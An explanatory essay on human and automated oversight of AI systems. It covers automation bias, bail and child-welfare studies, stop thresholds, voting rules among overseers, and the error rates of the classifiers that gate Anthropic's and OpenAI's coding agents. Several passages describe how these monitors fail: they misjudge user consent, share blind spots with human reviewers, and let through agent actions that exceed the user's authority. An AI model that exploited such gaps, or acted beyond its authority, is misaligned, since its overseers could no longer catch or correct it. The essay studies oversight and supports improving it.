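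A person or program that only reads a command cannot see some of its dangers. The command "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the prompt does not show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records its effects. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In tests with harm hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, 7.8 per cent of tasks ended in harm under Caper, against at least 35.3 per cent under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1 per cent of the matching harmless tasks. The researchers designed both Caper and those tests. They also ran Anthropic's auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier,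 so the comparison does not measure the product that customers use.

The same record of effects could go to a human reviewer. Her prompt would show that the command deletes 212 source files and the project's history, instead of showing only "make clean", and even a tired person might stop to read that. The method works only for effects that the computer can undo, so Caper cuts off the network while it tries a command. It can report that the command tried to contact a bank, but not what the bank would have done with the payment.

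## When people overrule a machine's advice, are they right?

A reviewer with plenty of time and a clear prompt can still decide wrongly. Many overseers work with a program that recommends an answer, such as a diagnosis or the release of a defendant, which they can accept or replace with their own. Their review improves the results only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

Suppose a program sorts 100 cases into two categories and gets 73 right. A person then reviews every answer.

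| | Review helps | Review harms |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 73 | 73 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 20 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Right answers she overturns | 3 of 73 | 9 of 73 |
| **Right after review** | **90** | **69** |

The totals come from a real experiment described in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). People classified photographs of birds and looked for fake hotel reviews, with help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. Together, the people and the AI were right 90 per cent of the time on the birds and 69 per cent on the reviews. The numbers of corrected and overturned answers are invented to fit those totals.

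The reviewer in the right-hand column has some ability to tell good answers from bad. She rejects 19 per cent of the wrong ones and 12 per cent of the right ones. She still does harm, because there are nearly three times as many right answers for her to spoil. If p is the program's accuracy, her review raises it only when

share of wrong answers rejected / share of right answers rejected > p / (1 − p)

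To improve the results of a program that is 73 per cent accurate, she must reject wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate of correct ones. At 95 per cent accuracy the ratio is 19, and at 99 per cent it is 99. A reviewer who improved last year's results may therefore worsen those of a more accurate program this year, even if she is just as skilled. When there are only two possible answers, the requirement is that more than half of her overrides be correct. In the table, 20 of 23 overrides are correct on the left and 5 of 14 on the right.

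People working alone classified 81 per cent of the birds correctly but only 55 per cent of the hotel reviews, hardly better than guessing. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than a machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust its advice.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants without one. They missed events the aid did not point out and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments showed otherwise.

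The best-known medical figures come from a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A newer study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how readers of brain scans responded when an AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery).

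| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice → wrong advice | Harmless scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. But very experienced readers still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice, and the aneurysm study had only nine readers, so its reassuring last row could be due to chance. The mammogram figures also don't measure how often an AI misleads radiologists at work, which depends partly on how often a real product errs. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar results for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

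People may also follow a machine because doing so protects them from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it in defence.

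Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual habits. The rate of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny made judges follow the advice more often without making their decisions more accurate. A warning about automation bias would probably have little effect on someone who follows a machine's advice because of such scrutiny.

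### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

People also reject good advice, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, while studies of aversion mostly concern forecasts of what people will do. Even excellent forecasts are sometimes wrong, so users see plenty of mistakes.

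Bail decisions require judges to predict what defendants will do if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these decisions in a large American city where the law required judges to release most defendants before trial while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

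A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more lenient. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. The judge had detained some of those 80, and nobody can know whether they would have missed a court date if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

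Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random ones. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so the findings do not depend on whom the police chose to rearrest.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information that it lacked. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did and had about as many years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight than their colleagues on mental health, drug use and money, and less on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant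 had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

These judges had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. The report contained some facts the algorithm ignored, such as warnings from court staff, but the weaker judges gave too little weight to the useful ones. The result is therefore strong evidence against letting people overrule a score after reading only a short file, but weaker evidence about a doctor who can examine the patient.

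### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied people who had more information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, making some families' scores too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked whether the staff had noticed the errors.

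Staff were often right, at least when a displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake, though some of the mislabelled cases may have deserved a visit anyway.

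The staff could listen to the caller and look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe both mattered, but a study of past records cannot prove it. Staff trained with the score from their first day might have trusted it more.

The two studies also tested different tasks. The bail judges competed with an algorithm that worked, while the hotline staff corrected one that was broken, and the same person could fail at the first task and succeed at the second. Suppose human review results in one fewer right answer per 100 cases when a tool works, but 15 more when it is faulty. If all errors are equally bad, review is worthwhile when the tool is faulty more than one-sixteenth of the time, or about 6 per cent. An automatic comparison of the hotline tool's inputs with the county's own records might have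 caught its fault more cheaply.

### A discriminatory adviser

European law relies on overseers partly to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one applicant from each pair, and earned more if that applicant performed well on a test task or repaid more money.

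Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI advice, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women.

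Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, because participants rejected so much advice. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. But they rejected fair and discriminatory advice equally often, so an auditor who took a high override rate as proof of independent judgment would have wrongly passed them. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note in a study of recruiting that comparable tests remain scarce.

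### Hundreds of experiments together

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

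That average covers two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

Most of those systems predate today's generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI only, with almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results in 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

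AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong. The agents also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models are probably older than the ones companies use now. It still matters that the same pattern appeared in a different set of studies on a different kind of AI. As models improve, there will be more tasks on which the AI does better alone, and giving a less accurate person the final say on those tasks will do more harm.

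Neither analysis settles whether to keep an overseer. Both measure average performance, but an overseer's main job may be to prevent rare disasters, which hardly affect an average. Where the law forbids full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, the useful comparison is between a person working with the AI and a person working alone.

Both analyses offer some support for dividing a task so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In the 2026 data, divided work was associated with better results, but the studies that used it may have differed in other ways.

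### Does oversight legitimise flawed tools?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that the requirement for a human overseer can do harm. His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments use algorithms that can be inaccurate, biased or blind to a person's circumstances.
2. Policies permit this on condition that a human oversees the decisions.
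3. The condition protects people only if overseers can recognise and correct bad outputs.
4. Most of the evidence suggests that they cannot.
5. The condition nevertheless reassures politicians and the public, and it shifts blame from the officials who chose the tool to the staff who use it.
6. Such policies therefore legitimise flawed tools without making them safe.

Green defends the claim about overseers' abilities against each kind of policy he found. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, and an agency can satisfy them by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Others give staff discretion, which people often use badly. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight by people who have the authority to override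 the tool, understand it and think independently. Green replies that this authority permits bad overrides as well as good ones, that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and that automation bias persists after training.

Green's example of false reassurance is a 2016 case, *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The case shows that a court relied on human oversight to justify a tool it distrusted, but not that it would otherwise have banned the tool. Green has less evidence for his claim about politics than for his claim about human judgment.

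The main reply is that people may have information the machine lacks. A hotline worker hears what the caller says, and the best bail judges evidently found useful information in the file. Green would answer that if a tool leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the tool. That works for a missing database field, but it is hard to create fields in advance for everything a frightened neighbour might say on the telephone.

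Green is right about overseers who have the same information as the machine, or less, and never learn how their decisions turned out. Requiring their oversight slows decisions and provides someone to blame. The reply to Green holds when overseers have their own source of information, can do the job without the tool, and make different mistakes from the machine's. Managers can test whether their office meets those conditions, and Green would require them to. He wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using the tool.

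### Making people think before they accept

Interfaces that force people to reflect interrupt the habit of accepting advice at a glance. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer to appear, or click to request it. These designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

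Users who dislike a prompt may look for a way around it. Answering first also takes more time. If checking a recommendation takes one minute and deciding from scratch takes four, a reviewer who always answers first can handle 120 cases in a 480-minute day instead of 480. Asking her to answer first in a random tenth of cases would reduce that only to about 370. The sample would also make it possible to tell which of her changes corrected the machine and which made a right answer wrong.

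The evidence for explanations is weaker, though they are more popular with designers. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from the AI when it explained its advice. That may only be because they followed the advice more often, which raises the average score when the AI is usually right but doesn't help people catch its mistakes.

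Telling reviewers to check everything can also fail. Faas and colleagues held workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.

Feedback might improve overrides. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, though the experiment did not test whether this helps.

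An organisation could use the same data to decide who may overrule the machine. The bail results suggest that this could matter more than any prompt, since one judge in ten improved on the machine's advice and most of the others made the results worse. But estimating one person's success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 overrides that someone can check, and nobody may ever learn whether it was right to reject a job applicant or detain a defendant. Assigning cases to reviewers at random, as the bail court roughly did, would at least let the organisation compare reviewers' results.

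## When should an overseer stop the system, and how many people should decide?

An overseer reviewing an agent's work rarely knows for sure whether an action is dangerous. She sees an unfamiliar supplier or an odd file path and has to decide whether it is suspicious enough to justify stopping the agent. Her results depend on how well she can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones and on how much suspicion she needs before she acts. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

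### Where to draw the line

Suppose the overseer rates how dangerous each action looks on a scale. Harmless actions mostly score low and dangerous ones high, but the two groups overlap because some harmless actions look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. If the scores in each group form a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The experiments on long watches used d′ to measure ability. The overseer picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and stops every action that scores above it.

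Moving the criterion trades one kind of error for the other. An overseer with a d′ of about 2.5 could have any of these results:

| Harmless actions she stops | Dangerous actions she misses |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 73% |

Her ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones is the same in all four rows. Telling her to be more careful only moves her up the table. To reduce both errors, she needs better information, such as a prompt that lists the files a command will delete. If that raised her d′ to 3.5, she could miss only 3 per cent of dangerous actions while stopping 5 per cent of harmless ones.

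A watcher's detection rate can fall because she has become more reluctant to report anything or because she has become worse at telling signals from noise. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that false alarms can be used to distinguish the two, because they fall in the first case and rise in the second. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers in its experiment, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session because they had become worse at recognizing them or more willing to approve everything.

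### What each mistake costs

The right criterion for stopping the system depends on the loss from each kind of error. Let p be the probability that the system is doing something dangerous, F the loss from stopping it needlessly and M the loss from failing to stop it when it is dangerous.

1. If the overseer stops the system, she loses F only if it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
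2. If she lets it run, she loses M only if it was dangerous, so the expected cost is p × M.
3. Stopping is cheaper when p × M > (1 − p) × F.
4. Rearranged, that means she should stop when p > F / (F + M).

An overseer's stopping threshold is the chance of danger above which she should stop the system. It equals the cost of a needless halt divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed danger. Suppose a needless halt costs a company £50,000 in lost work and a missed danger costs £5 million. The threshold is 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1 per cent. If she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of danger, letting the system run costs £100,000 on average and stopping it costs £49,000. She should stop it, even though 98 of every 100 such stops will be needless.

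In the 1970s Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed the same rule for deciding when to treat a patient who may not be ill, though it is not widely used outside teaching. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that the cost of each error is the difference in outcome between the wrong choice and the right one. For an overseer, M is therefore only the harm that a stop would still prevent. If half of the £5 million has already been lost, M is £2.5 million and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent.

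Nixon and colleagues also rearrange the rule for cases where nobody can put a price on the harm. If the chance of danger is p, acting is worthwhile when a miss would be at least (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm. When p is 20 per cent, that ratio is four. An overseer may not know what a leak of customer records would cost, but she can probably say whether it would be at least four times as bad as an afternoon's delay.

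An overseer can also act on much weaker suspicion if she has a narrower control. Holding one suspicious £2,000 payment until the afternoon might cost £10 in staff time, so the threshold is about 0.5 per cent. If she can only halt all the company's payments, at a cost of £50,000, and only that one payment is at risk, she should be 96 per cent sure before she does it.

The formula treats one loss of £5 million as equal to 100 losses of £50,000. A company that would go bankrupt after losing £5 million should stop its system sooner than the formula implies. Deaths are even harder to include, but anyone who decides how readily to stop a dangerous machine has implicitly weighed them.

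### Keeping the estimate separate from the costs

An overseer must estimate p to use the threshold, and people often estimate badly. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease. An overseer who has heard how harmful a miss would be may also inflate her estimate and then apply a low threshold to it, which counts the harm twice.

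AI reviewers have a related problem, which is that the probabilities they state can change with what they are told about the consequences of errors. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers to judge 720 software changes, half of which failed a set of tests. One prompt said that accepting a faulty change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and gave the matching threshold for rejection, about a 9 per cent chance of a fault. Compared with a prompt that made the two errors equally bad, this shifted the stated probabilities by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the evidence was identical. The shifts went in different directions, and for three of the four reviewers they were clearly larger than the ordinary variation between repeated answers.

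With the tenfold penalty, every reviewer's decisions led to a larger loss than rejecting all the changes would have. When a program applied the 9 per cent threshold to the probabilities the reviewers had given under equal penalties, the losses fell for all four reviewers, but the program accepted at most 2.25 per cent of the changes. If danger is common and the evidence is weak, a low threshold stops nearly everything, and the money is better spent on improving the evidence.

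The experiment tested models, so it doesn't show how much the same information would sway a person. The precaution is still easy to take, because managers can set the threshold in advance and leave the overseer to judge the evidence. Few people can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance, so a written list of signs that require a stop may be more useful than a number. One such sign could be an agent using a credential from outside its task. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause suspicious activity unless they can clear the alert doesn't need a percentage either.

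### When danger is rare

How far an alarm should raise the overseer's estimate depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the classifier that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. It blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones. Anthropic does not know how common dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions would turn out as follows:

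| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

Only 83 of the 483 blocks, about one in six, would be correct. With the same classifier, two blocks in three would be correct if one action in 100 were dangerous, but only one block in 49 if one action in 10,000 were dangerous.

A poor detector's alarms can be correct more often than a good one's. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8 per cent of the rest, far worse than Anthropic's figures. Yet 27 of its 49 blocks were correct, because more than half of the 253 actions in the test exceeded the user's authority. This is a second-hand account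 of an unusually hard test, but it shows why the share of correct alarms is a bad measure of a detector.

By the threshold rule, blocking is worthwhile even though only one block in six is correct, as long as a miss does at least five times as much harm as a false alarm. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, while a miss can destroy a live database. The rule also applies to what the classifier allows. About one allowed action in 5,900 would be dangerous, which is too many if a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless check. Actions with stakes that high need another safeguard even when the classifier allows them.

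Anthropic's two error rates come from different samples, so the table is only a rough guide. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions in its employees' work. The miss rate comes from 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. This second sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

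The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. It misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions and stops 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. The second stage reasons about each action the first has flagged before giving a final answer. In the example above, it would release about 8,100 harmless actions and about ten dangerous ones. Since it prevents about 780 needless blocks for each additional miss, it is worth using if a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, but not if it does 1,000 times as much. A company could therefore let the second stage release ordinary commands but not deletions of live data.

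In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In August, Anthropic reported that improvements had cut the classifier's miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent on attacks designed by Apollo Research. Anthropic published no new false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier has become better at recognising danger or just blocks more often.

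OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox without review, and the reviewer refused seven of the other 720. Even if all seven refusals were mistaken, false alarms would affect less than 0.1 per cent of all actions. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of artificial examples of an agent exceeding its authority, but again the catch rate and the false-alarm rate come from different samples.

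### Alarms that are usually false

An alarm that relies on a person to act can lose its effect if most earlier alarms were false, whereas an automatic block works whether or not anyone believes the alarm.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were genuine. About 90 per cent matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were genuine, they answered roughly a quarter of all alarms. Most of the other students answered all or none.

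Matching, or answering alarms at the rate at which they are genuine, is rarely the best policy, though it feels reasonable. If a person can't tell which alarms are genuine, and ignoring a genuine one does more than three times as much harm as answering a false one, she should answer every alarm, even when only a quarter are genuine. In the Claude Code example, an overseer who answered one alarm in six at random would catch about 14 of the 83 dangers that the classifier had already found.

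Other evidence is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment in which people ignored road-hazard warnings whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied equally often with warnings that had different false-alarm rates. Drivers can check the road themselves, which may explain some of the difference. An overseer who sees only a red light has to judge it by how accurate it has been in the past.

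In adult intensive care, devices raise about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80 per cent need no action, according to earlier research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Designers set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that the resulting false alarms can make people slower to respond, or less likely to respond at all.

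People sometimes switch the alarm off. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, recall that when the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, killing 11 people, the oil rig's general alarm was off so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m. A false alarm can therefore do harm beyond the interruption itself, and F should include the harm to people's response to the next alarm.

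People who buy alarms may overlook this. Ugarov and colleagues let 207 participants pay for warnings about a possible $20 loss, which they could avoid by spending $5. Participants paid too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. When the loss was unlikely, they did not lower their offers enough as false alarms became more costly. The explanation that best fit the results was that they did not distinguish false alarms from misses. Managers choosing a monitor for rare dangers could make the same mistake and buy one with so many false alarms that their overseers soon learn to ignore it.

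### Three overseers and four voting rules

Adding overseers can reduce either missed dangers or unnecessary stops, depending on how many must agree before the system stops. Suppose three people each miss 30 per cent of dangerous actions and stop 5 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Who can stop the action | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
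| One overseer working alone | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Only all three together | 65.7% | 0.01% |

If any one of the three people can stop an action, a dangerous action gets through only when all three miss it, which has probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. The probability that at least one of them stops a harmless action is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. If two must agree, a dangerous action gets through when at least two people miss it, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6 per cent. The probability that at least two agree to stop a harmless action is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7 per cent.

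Requiring two of three overseers to vote for a stop reduces both missed disasters and needless stops compared with a single overseer. Letting any one of the three stop the action prevents far more disasters than the two-vote rule but causes about 20 times as many needless stops. Which rule is better depends on what information the three overseers see.

When overseers review ordinary actions, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, letting any one of them stop an action rather than requiring two votes causes over 700 more needless stops for each additional danger caught. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, two votes are better. When they review only actions that the classifier has flagged, about one in six of which is dangerous, the single-vote rule causes only three or four more needless stops for each additional danger caught, so one vote should be enough. A company can use both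 rules, requiring a majority for routine review and a single vote once something has raised suspicion.

### When overseers share a blind spot

The table depends heavily on the assumption that the three people err independently. Suppose that one-fifth of dangerous actions look harmless on the screen they all use, so all three miss them. On the remaining dangerous actions, each person misses 12.5 per cent, independently of the others. Each person's overall miss rate is still 30 per cent, but if any one of them can stop an action, the group misses 20.2 per cent of dangerous actions instead of 2.7 per cent. Adding more overseers who use the same screen could not reduce that below 20 per cent.

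In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers' errors overlapped with the classifier's. The testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. The classifier probably tended to allow the same commands that looked safe to the testers.

Kudum and colleagues found that a second AI model did little to complement the first. Combining its score with the strongest reviewer's produced only a small, uncertain improvement. The second model alone was more accurate than any of the three weaker reviewers, so it was closer to a replacement for them than an independent check.

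Overseers can also make each other less careful. Suppose an overseer who misses 30 per cent of dangers gets a colleague, and each begins to rely on the other. Either can stop the system, so a danger gets through only if both miss it. If each now misses 60 per cent, then even with otherwise independent errors the pair misses 36 per cent (0.6²), more than the first overseer missed alone.

Overseers are more likely to make different mistakes if they have different information. One overseer could read the agent's log while the other checks the bank's records, and each could record a decision before seeing the other's. If both rely on the same AI-written summary of the log, neither will see what it leaves out. Giving both overseers the same planted test cases would show how often they miss the same ones.

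### Cords, stop-work authority and two keys

Toyota gives the first decision to whoever is closest to the problem. An assembly worker who notices a fault can summon a team leader by pulling a cord above the line or, in many plants, pressing a button. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, then stops unless the leader has resolved the problem and canceled the call.

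Anthropic's classifier also follows a very sensitive check with a more careful one. At Toyota, though, the line stops if the team leader is absent, so a worker's warning cannot sit in a queue. The short delay is safe because a badly fitted door rarely hurts anyone in the next minute. An agent about to delete a database could do so before a second person responds, so the equivalent design would hold the deletion first and then call that person.

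Workers on offshore drilling platforms cannot always wait for a second opinion before stopping dangerous work. US rules tightened after the Deepwater Horizon disaster require operators to give everyone on a platform the authority to stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Only the person with ultimate authority on the platform may decide that the danger has passed and work can resume, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

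People with the authority to stop an operation do not always use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority, but the operation continued after a pressure test of the well gave troubling readings. Someone who expects a reprimand for a needless stop will wait for stronger evidence of danger, whatever the company's written policy.

When two people must agree before a dangerous action can happen, either of them can stop it. In the control centres for American Minuteman nuclear missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Many companies likewise require two signatures on a large payment.

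Requiring two approvals reduces missed dangers when the rule applies to actions, but increases them when it applies to halts. At the error rates in the table, two overseers miss 9 per cent of dangers if both must approve an action, and 51 per cent if both must approve a halt. A company could impose the second requirement by accident if it demands two approvals for every critical change to its live systems and counts an emergency halt as one.

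Requiring agreement before a stop makes sense when each detector is very reliable and a stop is expensive. Many nuclear reactors shut down automatically when two of four sensors indicate a dangerous condition, so one faulty sensor can't shut down the plant. The system fails to shut down only if at least three sensors miss the danger. If each sensor independently misses one danger in 1,000, that happens in about four of every billion dangers. Human overseers who each miss three dangers in ten are too unreliable for this rule.

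### Easy to stop, harder to restart

The offshore rules let one person stop the work, but only someone with more authority can restart it. An AI company could do the same. Its overseers often have to decide whether to stop the system within seconds and with little information, and waiting for a colleague's consent may use up that time. Once the system is in a safe state, the company can take longer to find out what happened and decide whether to restart.

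Restarting a system may also require more than one reviewer's clearance. Suppose an overseer halts an agent after an alarm that has a 17 per cent chance of being genuine, and the company will restart the agent only if the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. Reviewers with the error rates in the table would each clear 95 per cent of harmless cases but also 30 per cent of dangerous ones. If the first reviewer clears the agent, the chance of danger falls to about 6 per cent. A second clearance reduces it to 2 per cent, and a third brings it below 1 per cent.

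That assumes the reviewers are independent. If they share the blind spot described above, three clearances would still leave a chance of nearly 5 per cent. Finding out why the alarm went off, or checking the bank's own records, would be more useful than another clearance from someone who has read the same log.

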